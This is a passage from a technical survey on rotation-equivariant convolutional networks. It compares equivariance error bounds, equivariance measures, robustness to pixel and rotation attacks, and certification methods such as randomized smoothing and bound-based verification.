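*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* bounds the error of a single layer whose filters use interpolation. Let I(u, y) be the weight that pixel y receives when the software interpolates at the point u. For a rotation g, the paper defines

Δ(g) = the largest value of |I(gu, y) − Σ_z I(u, z) I(gz, y)| over all points u and pixels y.

The first weight comes from reading the original image directly. The sum comes from rotating the image onto the grid and then interpolating again. They agree for a quarter turn, so Δ is zero. For the pixel at (1, 0) and the point that a 45-degree turn carries onto it, bilinear interpolation gives a direct weight of 1 and a sum of 0.379, the same number that two 45-degree rotations gave in the 3 by 3 example. So Δ(45°) is at least 0.62.

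For a rotation without a shift, the layer's error is at most

C (2Δ(g) + n_a^(−α)) S.

S is the sum of the lengths of the feature vectors at all pixels, and n_a is the number of directions at which the layer samples each ring of a filter. The exponent α is 1 for linear interpolation and 0 for nearest-neighbour interpolation. The theorem assumes bounded weights. C depends on that bound, the filter's radius, the number of dimensions and the interpolation method, but the paper gives no value for it.

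With S = 100 and 16 directions, the bound is at least 130C at 45 degrees and about 6C at a quarter turn. The true error at a quarter turn is zero, because the turn maps both the pixels and the 16 directions onto themselves. The bound also seems loose because S covers the whole image, while each output depends only on nearby pixels. Even if C were known, a certificate would still have to account for the remaining layers.

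### Bounds for a whole network

*Fourier Series Expansion Based Filter Parametrization for Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) bounded the error of single layers by assuming that the image and the filters are samples of smooth functions. *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023) extended this approach to a network of N layers and to every angle. The difference between rotating before the network and rotating after it is at most

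C₁h² + C₂ph/t,

where h is the pixel spacing, p the filter width in pixels and t the number of orientations. The constants are

```
𝓕  = product over all layers i of n_(i−1) p² F_i

C₁ = 2N𝓕 Σ_i [ H_i F₀/F_i + 2(G_i/F_i) Σ_(m<i) G_m F₀/F_m
                + 2 G_i G₀/F_i + H₀ ]

C₂ = 2π G₀ 𝓕 (2W/p + 2N)
```

W is the longer side of the image in pixels, and n_(i−1) is the number of channels that enter layer i. F₀, G₀ and H₀ are limits on the brightness, slope and curvature of the continuous image, and F_i, G_i and H_i are the corresponding limits for the filters of layer i. Each filter must also be zero beyond a distance of (p + 1)h/2 from its centre.

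The paper describes these conditions as easy to satisfy in practice. Finite limits exist for any smooth image, but a certificate needs their values, and one cannot tell from a stored image how steeply the scene changes between its pixels.

We can judge the bound by comparing it with the largest possible score. If n counts the orientation channels separately, layer i multiplies the largest value it receives by at most n_(i−1)p²F_i. Every score therefore lies between −F₀𝓕 and F₀𝓕, and no margin can exceed 2F₀𝓕. The lemma can certify an image only if e is below F₀𝓕.

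Multiplying out the part of the bound that depends on the number of orientations gives

C₂ph/t = 4πG₀𝓕(Wh + Nph)/t.

The product Wh is the width of the picture, which stays the same when the pixels become finer, so only more orientations reduce this part. This makes sense because an angle can lie up to π/t from the nearest built-in orientation, and a rotation by π/t moves the edge of the picture by an amount proportional to its width.

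Take an image 28 pixels wide whose brightness lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 0.4 per pixel, which is gradual for a handwritten digit. For a network with four layers of 5 by 5 filters and eight orientations, this part alone is about 30𝓕. Getting it below 𝓕 would take more than 240 orientations.

The h² part looks more promising, but small filters undo it. A smooth filter that reaches F_i and falls back to zero within a distance of (p + 1)h/2 must have a curvature of at least 16F_i/((p + 1)h)². Putting this into C₁ gives

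C₁h² ≥ 32N²F₀𝓕/(p + 1)².

The pixel spacing has cancelled out. The table gives this minimum as a multiple of F₀𝓕, which must be below 1 for a certificate.

| Filter width | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 pixels | 0.9 | 3.6 | 14 |
| 7 pixels | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

With filters of these sizes, the bound cannot certify any image for a network of two or more layers. The error bound falls with the square of the pixel spacing only if each filter covers a fixed area of the scene, which means it must span more pixels as the grid becomes finer. A four-layer network would need filters at least 22 pixels wide for the bound to certify any image. Real networks are even further from a certificate, because positive and negative weights partly cancel and keep actual margins well below 2F₀𝓕.

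Later papers adapted the bound to other architectures. *Rotation-Equivariant Self-Supervised Method in Image Denoising* (2025) covers a complete U-Net, a network that shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them. The pixel spacing h doubles at each downsampling step, so h² quadruples. *Rotation Equivariant Arbitrary-scale Image Super-Resolution* (2025) shows that its network has no equivariance error at quarter turns, and bounds the error at other angles in terms of the pixel spacing and the number of orientations. Bai and colleagues concede that nobody can make the pixels infinitely fine and the orientations infinitely many. In their illustration, a network with four orientations turned circular features nearly square.

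### When the transformation itself is a guess

Tan and colleagues, whose layers learn the transformation group from the data, have to allow for learning the wrong one. Three numbers describe their group: an angle and two stretch factors. If w holds the learned values and ŵ the values that fit the data, their whole-network bound is

C̃‖w − ŵ‖ + Ch².

It applies only to the discrete transformations in the group, not to the angles in between. The smoothness assumptions are the same as before, and C is a similar sum of slopes and curvatures multiplied by 𝓕. The new constant is

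C̃ = Σ_i 24F₀(p + 1)h G_i𝓕/F_i.

A filter that falls from F_i to zero within (p + 1)h/2 must have a slope of at least 2F_i/((p + 1)h), so C̃ is at least 48NF₀𝓕. With four layers, an error of 0.0053 in one stretch factor pushes the bound past F₀𝓕, and the lemma can no longer certify anything. Moreover, ŵ is unknown, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge having no theoretical guarantee that training will find it.

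They also define the rotated image as a new set of samples from the smooth function, which corresponds to turning the camera. A certificate for a rotated image file would have to add the interpolation error. The network outputs an image, so a classifier would need a further bound for the step that pools this image into scores.

These theorems explain why finer grids and more orientations help, provided the filters keep their physical size. But none is tight enough to certify an image for networks with small filters, which most networks use.

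### Averages and worst cases

Measured errors are much smaller than these bounds. *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator* also reports the relative error of its networks on photographs, averaged over 10 random angles and 100 images:

| Network | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.851 |
| 1 orientation | 0.852 |
| 2 orientations | 0.648 |
| 4 orientations | 0.428 |
| 8 orientations | 0.259 |
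| 12 orientations | 0.175 |
| 24 orientations | 0.068 |

The error falls about sixfold as the number of orientations rises from 4 to 24, which is consistent with the 1/t in the theorem. This is good evidence for the theory's account of what drives the error, but the lemma requires the largest error for one image, which an average can hide. If 999 tests change a score by 0.08 and one changes it by 20, the average change is only 0.1. An image with a margin of 3 looks safe by that average, but the rotation that changed the score by 20 could easily change its label.

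How much a relative error in the final features can change the class scores depends on the length of the features and the weights of the last layer. Suppose the features have length 100 and their relative error is 0.068, so the error has length 6.8. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 2, the difference between the two scores can change by as much as 13.6. The change is that large only if the error points in the worst direction, but a proof has to allow for that case.

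More testing can limit how often the label is likely to change. If the label stays the same in 1,000 independent tests, each with a random image and a random angle, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 0.3 percent of such pairs change the label. A hospital might find this useful, but the limit does not apply when someone chooses the angle to find the exceptions. Searching for the worst angle does not provide a guarantee either, because it gives only a lower limit on e.

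### Measures that assume how features turn

A different way to measure the error is to look at very small rotations. Schlesinger and colleagues describe the method of Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, which uses the rate of change

L(x) = d/dθ [R_θ⁻¹ f(R_θ x)] at θ = 0.

The expression in brackets rotates the input, applies the network and undoes the rotation on the features. For an equivariant network, the result does not depend on θ, so the derivative is zero. Dividing the length of L(x) by the length of f(x) gives a relative error.

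To undo the rotation, one must know how it changes the features. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, Gruver and colleagues assume in practice that a rotation either leaves the features alone or only moves them to new positions. This is wrong for steerable networks, where a rotation also mixes the channels. For example, the harmonic response 2 + i of order 1 becomes e^(iθ)(2 + i) when the image turns by θ. If the response is assumed to stay the same, its rate of change at θ = 0, which is i(2 + i), is counted as error. This has the same magnitude as the feature, so the relative error is 1 even though the feature is exactly equivariant.

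Schlesinger and colleagues found almost exactly this value in a test on point clouds, which rotate without interpolation. The table compares the Lie-derivative measure with their own, which is 1 minus the centred kernel alignment. A lower value should mean a more equivariant network.

| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotated copies | 0.370 | 0.009 |
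| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative measure ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network scores well because its features barely respond to the input, so transforming the input changes them very little.

This criticism concerns hidden layers. The assumption is correct for class scores, which should stay the same under rotation. But the measure describes only a single angle, which is not enough for a certificate. A score of 5 + 3 cos θ has a rate of change of zero at θ = 0, but it drops from 8 to 5 after a quarter turn. A certificate for a range of angles would require a proven limit on the rate at every angle in the range. If the rate never exceeded 2 per radian between 0 and 30 degrees, no score could change by more than 1.05, so a margin above 2.1 would be enough.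 Proving such a limit for a deep network is hard, as it was for GeoRobust.

Centred kernel alignment doesn't assume how the features change when the image rotates, but it discards information that a label depends on. It equals 1 whenever rotating the image acts on the features as a fixed rotation or reflection of the feature space, such as multiplying every feature by −1. Schlesinger and colleagues tested an edge filter on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. A half turn reverses the filter's sign, but the original and new responses still determined each other exactly. A classifier that chose between two classes by that sign would change every label, and the alignment would still be 1.

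Aliasing, like interpolation damage, barely changes the alignment. Schlesinger and colleagues subsampled the features of their steerable layer at the same angle of about 115 degrees. They computed the relative errors on 256 handwritten digits, using the correct rule for how the features turn.

| Features | Relative error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Subsampled | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
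| Blurred, then subsampled | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Plain subsampling raised the relative error by 62 percent, and blurring first removed most of the increase. The alignment moved slightly in the wrong direction both times. The relative errors are therefore the better guide for finding and repairing aliasing, but they too were measured on a sample of digits and guarantee nothing about a new digit.

### Extending a certificate with an approximate symmetry

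Approximate equivariance could still help by stretching a certificate that comes from somewhere else. Schuchardt and colleagues prove the exact version. They call a prediction robust if it changes by at most δ when someone alters the input slightly, applies any transformation g from the group and then undoes g on the output. For an exactly equivariant model, the transformation makes no difference, because

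g⁻¹·f(gx′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′).

A proof that covers the altered inputs x′ therefore also covers all their transformed versions. Schuchardt and colleagues warn that interpolation can break a model's equivariance, in which case the first equality fails.

Suppose a proof guarantees a margin of at least m for every image in some set, and g changes each of their scores by at most e. By the margin lemma, the transformed images have a margin of at least m − 2e, so g cannot change their labels if m exceeds 2e. The bound e has to hold for every image in the set, so measuring it only at the original image is not enough.

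Suppose a verifier has proved that a C_8 classifier keeps a margin of at least 3 for all rotations from −22.5 to 22.5 degrees. Exact quarter turns extend the proof to half of the circle without further checking. If a 45-degree turn changes no score by more than 1 on any of the verified images, the margin is at least 1 on the other half. But that half of the proof applies to images that have been rotated, and so interpolated, twice. Turning an image by 15 degrees and then by 45 gives a different image from a single rotation by 60 degrees. The verifier can avoid both the second interpolation and the need to bound the score change by checking the angles from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees directly. This doubles its work, and exact quarter turns then cover the rest of the circle.

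## Whether built-in symmetry helps against pixel perturbations

An attacker who can rotate an image file can usually alter its pixels too. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable than ordinary networks to geometric attacks such as rotation on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry also protects against small changes to pixel values.

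### The same radius in every pose

Suppose a classifier f is exactly invariant under transformations that only permute pixels, such as quarter turns. Suppose also that someone has proved that its label at x survives every pixel change δ of length at most r. Then the same radius holds at every transformed copy gx:

```
f(gx + δ) = f(g(x + g⁻¹δ))      g only moves pixel values
          = f(x + g⁻¹δ)         f is invariant
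          = f(x)                g⁻¹δ is no longer than δ
          = f(gx)
```

The proof works whether r limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ or the largest change to any one pixel, because permuting the entries of δ affects neither. It fails for interpolated rotations because they change lengths and leave the scores only approximately the same.

If a perturbation δ changes the label that an exactly invariant classifier gives an image x, then the transformed perturbation gδ changes the label of the transformed image gx. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues conclude in *Can we have it all?* that the best attack of a given size fools such a classifier equally often on original and transformed images.

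Nothing in the proof makes r larger. Take the four-pixel image with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a classifier that labels an image "bright" if its pixels sum to more than 9.99. The sum is 10 in all four poses, so the classifier is invariant under quarter turns. But lowering every pixel by 0.0025, a change of length only 0.005, brings the sum to 9.99 and changes the label in every pose.

What invariance does add is protection against combined attacks. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that for a task with a known symmetry, the distance between two images should be the distance that remains after the best alignment:

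d(x, x′) = min ‖x − gx′‖, taken over all g in G.

A quarter turn of the half-black, half-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes half of the pixels completely. The turned picture is a Euclidean distance of about 158 from the original, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not by itself cover it. If the classifier is invariant to the turn, the same certificate covers a turned copy with added pixel noise of length 0.3, because undoing the turn leaves a picture 0.3 from the original.

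### A defence without adversarial training

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, October 2025) reports that equivariant layers improve robustness to pixel attacks without adversarial training. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on attacked images and takes a lot of computation.

The experiments used two attacks that may change each pixel by at most ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and is usually stronger.

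The main design splits the first layer into parallel branches. One branch is an ordinary convolution, another is a p4 convolution, and a third applies the same filters to resized copies of the image. The network joins the branches' features and passes them to ordinary layers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD.

| Branches in the first layer | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49% | below 1% |
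| Ordinary and scale | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| Ordinary and rotation | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| All three | 29.62% | 6.04% |

On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network in which every convolution respects p4 came close to an ordinary network with adversarial training. Under PGD, the p4 network scored 65.0, 52.4 and 37.8 percent for ε = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, while the ordinary network scored 67.0, 54.0 and 42.1 percent. Under FGSM with ε = 0.05, the p4 network scored higher, with 60.2 percent against 57.3 percent.

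Other results in the paper make symmetry a less convincing explanation. When Wang and colleagues placed the equivariant layers after an ordinary layer instead of beside it, accuracy under stronger PGD attacks was almost zero. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise or fog, attacked with ε = 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.3 percent accuracy and the network with a rotation branch averaged 13.6 percent. The network with all three branches, which was the most accurate on clean photographs, scored 3.0 percent. None of the networks had a second ordinary branch, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of symmetry from that of extra features.

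### Equal slopes can all be steep

Wang and colleagues correctly observe that if a classifier is invariant under quarter turns, the gradient of its margin has the same length at an image x and at all its turned copies. This length measures how steeply the margin changes with the pixels. From this they infer that equivariant networks have smoother gradients and larger certified radii.

Equal gradients can still be large. In the four-pixel example, let the margin be 100 × (sum − 9.99). The margin is then 1 in every pose, and the gradient has four entries of 100, so its length is 200 in every pose. The ratio of margin to gradient length is again 0.005. The last step of the paper's proof also equates the steepest slope anywhere near the orbit with the slope at x, which does not follow from invariance. The theorem doesn't apply to the networks with parallel branches, because their ordinary layers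 break the symmetry.

A second theorem compares small changes along an image's orbit with small changes away from it. But the orbit under quarter turns consists of at most four separate images, so no small change can move along it. Even a continuous group of rotations would cover only one of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. Symmetry does not constrain how the gradient varies in the other directions, according to the paper's own appendix.

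The paper expresses its certified radii using CLEVER, a score that divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope near the image. This estimate, like GeoRobust's, comes from sampled points and can be too low if the slope is steeper between them, so the score is not a certificate.

Accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee robustness, because a better attack could lower it. FGSM and PGD both follow the network's gradient, so they can miss a small harmful change when the gradient is uninformative. Wang and colleagues don't report the number or size of their PGD steps, and they acknowledge that they used only small images and common attacks. They did not try attacks that work without gradients, or attacks that combine a rotation with a pixel change. Those tests are needed because it is surprising that a network could nearly match adversarial training without being trained on attacked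 images.

### Trade-offs with rotation

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath and colleagues prove that robustness to rotation comes at the expense of robustness to pixel changes for an artificial kind of image with a label y of 1 or −1. The centre pixel equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d pixels depends weakly on the label. Its average is 2/√d or −2/√d, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the signs of these averages form a fixed pattern in which every sign flips when the label does. Rotation moves these d pixels but not the centre one. According to the paper's supplement, the attacker may change each pixel by 4/√d, which is just enough to turn one label's pattern of averages into the other's.

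When p is 0.9, a classifier that reads only the centre pixel is right 90 percent of the time. Rotation doesn't change this, and neither does an attack if d is large. To reach 97 percent on rotated images, a classifier has to use the faint pixels, which an attacker can alter to cause errors. The theorem limits such a classifier's accuracy under attack to 89 percent.

The same reasoning gives a much lower limit on accuracy under attack. An attacked image looks like an unattacked image of the other class, so the classifier is right only where it would normally make a mistake. The misleading combination of centre and pattern appears in 90 percent of attacked images and 10 percent of unattacked ones, which makes it 9 times as common under attack. A classifier that misclassifies 3 percent of unattacked images can therefore be right on at most 9 × 3 = 27 percent of attacked images.

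The classifier that reads only the centre pixel is exactly invariant under rotation, and no classifier does better under this attack, so invariance itself does not reduce robustness here. Pixel robustness conflicts instead with high accuracy on rotated images, because the only pixel a classifier can rely on under the attack sometimes indicates the wrong class.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a similar trade-off when the dependable pixel can move. If the attacker may shift the image by up to three pixels along each axis, that pixel can end up in any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all 49 must rely on pixels with a faint signal, which noise can reverse. Relying on the dependable pixel makes the classifier resistant to noise, but lets the attacker defeat it by hiding that pixel among the others.

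Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary and p4 networks on images rotated over increasingly wide ranges, up to 180 degrees in either direction. As the range grew, more predicted labels stayed the same under rotation and fewer stayed the same under PGD attacks. Adversarial training with larger pixel changes had the opposite effect. Because these experiments changed the training data and kept the architecture fixed, they show that augmentation can reduce robustness to PGD, but not that building in p4 does. Kamath and colleagues found a better balance between the two kinds of robustness by attacking randomly rotated training images and gradually making both the rotations and the attacks harder.

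### Two dots and a shift-invariant network

The clearest case against built-in symmetry concerns shifts. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) uses two images that are grey (0) except at one shared pixel position, which is white (1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. The images are 2 apart, so the best classifier tolerates any change shorter than 1 to either image.

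If a linear classifier must give the same label wherever the dot appears, with shifts that wrap around at the edges, it has to weight every pixel equally, so it can use only the average brightness. In an image of d pixels, lowering each pixel by 1/d cancels the white dot's effect on that average. This change has a length of only 1/√d, which is 1/28, or about 0.036, for a 28 by 28 image.

Most of this loss comes from linearity, not from invariance. Consider the score

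s(x) = largest pixel value + smallest pixel value,

which is also unaffected by shifts. It is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. The shortest change that brings the white dot's score to zero lowers the dot by 0.5 and some other pixel by 0.5, and has a length of 0.71. No shift-invariant classifier can guarantee more for both images, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 apart. So invariance reduces the best possible radius from 1 to 0.71, whatever the size of the image.

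Training does not necessarily find the better classifier. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with average pooling learns the linear boundary from these two images. Real networks behaved similarly. Changing the label took a perturbation of length about 1 for a fully connected network, but only about 1/√d for a shift-invariant one.

Singla and colleagues varied the padding of a one-layer network with filters as large as the image, and tested it on handwritten digits. As padding increased, the share of images that kept the same label after a random shift rose from 18 to 98 percent, and the networks became less robust to pixel attacks. Varying the padding is a fairer test than comparing different architectures, though more padding also makes the final average cover many more positions. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust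 than the newer convolutional networks, but it also differs from them in many other ways.

Shift invariance can make a network easier or harder to fool, depending on the data. In one artificial dataset, each class consisted of 50 random patterns, and fooling the network took an average change of 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. When the classes consisted of sine and cosine waves, the figures were 0.129 and 0.272. Singla and colleagues suggest that this is because shifted copies of a random pattern point in many new directions, which brings the classes closer together, while a shifted wave is still a combination of the same sine and cosine.

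A classifier can also respond too little to pixel changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) concerns the tension between responding too little and responding too much. Suppose a classifier of the dot images keeps the label "white" for every change of length up to 1.2. Lowering the white pixel by 1.2 turns it into a faint black dot, which the classifier still calls white. The classifier passes the robustness test but mislabels the image, as an invariant classifier does when the true label varies within an orbit. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only if the correct label stays the same within it.

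### Certificates that use a known symmetry

In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) use the invariance of point-cloud classifiers to extend a robustness certificate, rather than relying on invariance to make the network more robust. Their first method certifies all inputs within the ordinary smoothing radius, along with every rotated copy of those inputs. This is valid because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the smoothed classifier keeps the base classifier's invariance.

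The gain from accounting for invariance is large when the attack includes a rotation. The point clouds of handwritten digits used in the test have an average length of 10.67, so rotating one by 2 degrees moves it by about 0.37. That is more than the ordinary method can certify with noise of σ = 0.1, since even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies gives a radius of only 0.32. When the test combined a random change of length 0.1 with a rotation, the ordinary method certified almost nothing at 2 degrees, while the invariance-aware method certified nearly the same share of digits at every angle up to 10 degrees.

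Their second method can also enlarge the certificate for changes that involve no rotation. The worst case in the ordinary theorem is a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. A rotation-invariant classifier cannot have such a boundary, so its worst case is less severe. With a noise level of σ = 0.5 and a winning share of 0.8, the certificate against stretching a cloud of length 0.01 grows from 0.4 to 0.73. But σ is 50 times the length of this cloud, and a practical classifier needs noise that is small compared with its input. In the rotation test on real point clouds, the second method certified no sample that the first had missed.

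For quarter turns of images, which Schuchardt and Günnemann do not cover, invariance cannot increase the guaranteed radius. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes the image in the same way whatever its orientation. A classifier that uses only the sum of the pixels is invariant to quarter turns, and its boundary is a plane perpendicular to this change. The worst case in the ordinary theorem is therefore still possible for an invariant classifier, so the guaranteed radius stays the same.

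Smoothing also has to preserve the symmetry of the base network. Schuchardt and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient. First, adding noise to a rotated image produces the same distribution as rotating noisy copies of the original. Second, if the network's outputs are rotated, the combined output rotates with them. Independent noise of equal strength at every pixel meets the first condition for quarter turns, but noise that is stronger in the top half of the image does not. A majority vote meets the second, both for a single label and for a map with one label per pixel. When both conditions hold, the certified outline of a tumour rotates with the tissue patch.

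With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 0.9 to 0.1, a p4-invariant base network gets a radius of 0.64 in all four poses from a single vote. An ordinary network could cover the same poses with a separate vote in each, provided that all four votes give the same label. The symmetry saves three of the four votes, or seven of eight if it includes reflections, but it doesn't increase the radius in any pose.

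## What each guarantee covers and what it costs

A symmetric network needs fewer votes to certify robustness to pixel changes in every pose, and its symmetry can reduce the range of angles to check for a rotation certificate. How much this helps depends on what each approach offers alone. Suppose the input is a square image that software may rotate about its centre by any angle.

The table compares four approaches. The smoothing column describes the method of Li and colleagues, and the verification column bounds like those of Cohen and colleagues. The approximate column covers networks with no proof for the rotation in question, because the angle lies between quarter turns or a stride skips some pixels.

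| | Exact quarter turns | Approximate equivariance | Smoothing | Verification with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles covered | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | none by proof | every angle in a chosen range | every angle in a chosen range |
| Images covered | all | none by proof | one at a time | one at a time |
| Kind of statement | deterministic, apart from rounding | measured average | true at a stated confidence, such as 99.9% | deterministic |
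| Interpolation | none needed | affects the error | bilinear | bilinear |
| Padding | the same on all four sides | affects the error | black outside a circle | one fixed rule |
| Training | four times the multiplications for the same number of weights | grows with the number of orientations | on noisy images | ordinary, or special training for tight bounds |
| Computation per image | one run | one run | thousands of runs; 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet | one run for the label; 0.002 to 4 seconds for the proof on small networks |
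| Accuracy on unrotated images | CIFAR-10: 93.4% (ordinary: 93.2%) | CIFAR-10: 94.8% | ImageNet: 46.2% (ordinary: 74.4%) | unchanged without special training |

The effect on accuracy depends on the images. Edixhoven and colleagues trained each network 100 times on handwritten digits. On upright digits, the exact p4 network reached 97.7 percent, while an ordinary network and an approximate p4 network both reached 98.5 percent. On randomly rotated digits, the exact and approximate p4 networks both reached 96.9 percent, while the ordinary network reached 91.6 percent.

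On photographs, keeping orientation until the end can help much more than that. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on photographs of pet breeds and aircraft models. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes.

| Network | Pets | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.1% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary, trained with quarter-turned copies | 47.0% | 16.0% |
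| C_4, final layer can use orientation | 71.4% | 57.0% |
| C_4, invariant output | 63.8% | 48.6% |

Making the output invariant lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points on each dataset, but the invariant network is still far more accurate than the ordinary one. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies lowers its accuracy without giving any guarantee. All these accuracies are low, so the differences might shrink with stronger networks.

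### Why the headline numbers cannot be ranked

A network that is exactly invariant to quarter turns is as accurate on turned images as on upright ones, so Edixhoven and colleagues' exact p4 network scores 93.4 percent on CIFAR-10 in all four orientations. Li and colleagues' smoothed network has a certified accuracy of 63.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for every angle within 30 degrees of upright. The two results overlap only at 0 degrees. The p4 network's certified accuracy within 30 degrees could be anything from 0 to 93.4 percent, and the smoothed network might mislabel every image at 90 degrees.

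Even two certified accuracies for the same range can be hard to compare. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 10 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 70.6 percent of 500 images, and Cohen and colleagues certified 65 percent of 100. The 65 percent figure has a sampling uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which is larger than the 5.6-point gap between the two results. It also comes from a small network that classified only 74 of the 100 images correctly, so at most 74 could have been certified. If each of the nine correctly classified but uncertified images changes label under some rotation within the range, no verifier could have certified more on that network.

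Certified accuracy depends on the accuracy of the classifier, the stability of its labels and the strength of the proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that the last two are independent. Heavy augmentation may make a network hard to fool without making that provable, while a linear classifier is easy to certify but may have tiny margins. A fairer comparison would use the same images, range, mask and interpolation, and would report both certified accuracy and accuracy at the worst angle found by a search. The classifier would still differ between methods, because smoothing replaces it with a vote.

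Certified accuracy also relies on correct labels, which a test set has but a new image does not. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate therefore cannot show whether an attacker has already altered the image, because a wrong label can be as stable as a right one. They add that attackers who can see certificates learn where not to search, and that developers should therefore show certificates only to trusted users.

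### A certificate over 90 degrees can cover the full circle

An exact quarter-turn symmetry can extend a certificate from a quarter of the circle to all of it. Let ρ_θ be a rotation of the plane about the middle of the image, and let I_x(u) be the interpolated value of image x at a point u, with padding outside the frame. Rotation software computes

(R_θ x)(p) = I_x(ρ_(−θ) p) for every pixel p.

Let Q be the exact quarter turn, which moves the value at pixel ρ_(−90) p to p. Then

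```
(R_(θ+90) x)(p) = I_x(ρ_(−θ) ρ_(−90) p)
                = (R_θ x)(ρ_(−90) p)
                = (Q R_θ x)(p)
```

The second line requires ρ_(−90) p to be a pixel, so the rotation has to be about the exact center of the image. Any fixed interpolation and padding rules work, because the same function I_x appears throughout. If the software applies a mask afterwards, the mask has to be unchanged by a quarter turn.

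For a classifier f that is exactly invariant under quarter turns, it follows that

f(R_(θ+90k) x) = f(Q^k R_θ x) = f(R_θ x) for every whole number k.

Every angle is a multiple of 90 degrees plus a remainder between −45 and 45. For example, 200 degrees is two quarter turns plus 20 degrees. A certificate from −45 to 45 degrees therefore covers the full circle. Each image involves only one interpolated rotation, followed by exact quarter turns, so the error from composing interpolated rotations does not matter.

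Schuchardt and Günnemann use the same step to extend a certified set of inputs to all its transformed copies. Here, the certified set contains the image at every angle from −45 to 45 degrees. They also wrote in 2022 that no certificates based on a network's weights existed for rotation-invariant models, but their paper is about points in space, where the invariance covers every rotation. A p4 network should not need a new kind of verifier, because its layers are ordinary convolutions with repeated weights, followed by pooling.

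The reduction does not always save computation. With pieces one degree wide, a verifier checks 90 pieces instead of 360. But if a p4 network has as many weights as an ordinary one, its extra multiplications may make each piece take about four times as long, which would cancel the saving. The verifier does save computation if the p4 network has only a quarter of the weights. If the invariance comes from averaging a finished classifier over four turns, the verifier has to bound four runs for each piece, which also cancels the saving.

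The greater benefit may be that the network only has to be stable over 90 degrees. Edixhoven and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by an average of about 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, so nearly all the training angles lay between 0 and 90. The exact p4 network was then almost equally accurate at every test angle, while the approximate p4 networks and the ordinary one became much less accurate at angles missing from the training data. This experiment measured accuracy rather than certificates, but it shows the same 90-degree repetition.

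Adding more orientations or reflections does not reduce the range of angles that needs a certificate below 90 degrees. A network with 16 orientations is still exact only for quarter turns on a square grid. If M mirrors an image and R_θ rotates it by θ with bilinear interpolation, then M R_θ x = R_(−θ) M x. A certificate for x from 0 to 45 degrees therefore covers the mirrored image from −45 to 0 degrees, but it covers x itself at those angles only if x is its own mirror image.

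### The same reduction with smoothing

The argument also holds for a smoothed classifier if its base classifier is exactly invariant. The noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, so a quarter turn only reorders it. Every class therefore keeps the same share of the vote, and the smoothed classifier is exactly invariant too. A certificate from Li and colleagues' method that covers −45 to 45 degrees then extends to the full circle with no increase in the probability of error. In practice, the program estimates the shares from new noise for each image, so it may abstain on a turned copy when the vote is close.

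Smoothing over random angles also preserves the symmetry. Bilinear rotation gives the same result whether an exact quarter turn comes before or after it, so rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates every copy in the vote by the same amount.

The range needed is realistic for digits, since Li and colleagues certified 97.4 percent of them within 50 degrees of upright. On CIFAR-10 their widest range was 30 degrees. Nobody appears to have tested the reduction. The closest experiment is in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which smooths one of Weiler and Cesa's equivariant networks. That network predicts the angle of a handwritten digit, and the certificate bounds how far the prediction can move when the pixels change. The paper's method certified a larger pixel change than an earlier method on 94 of 100 digits, but it did not certify a range of rotations.

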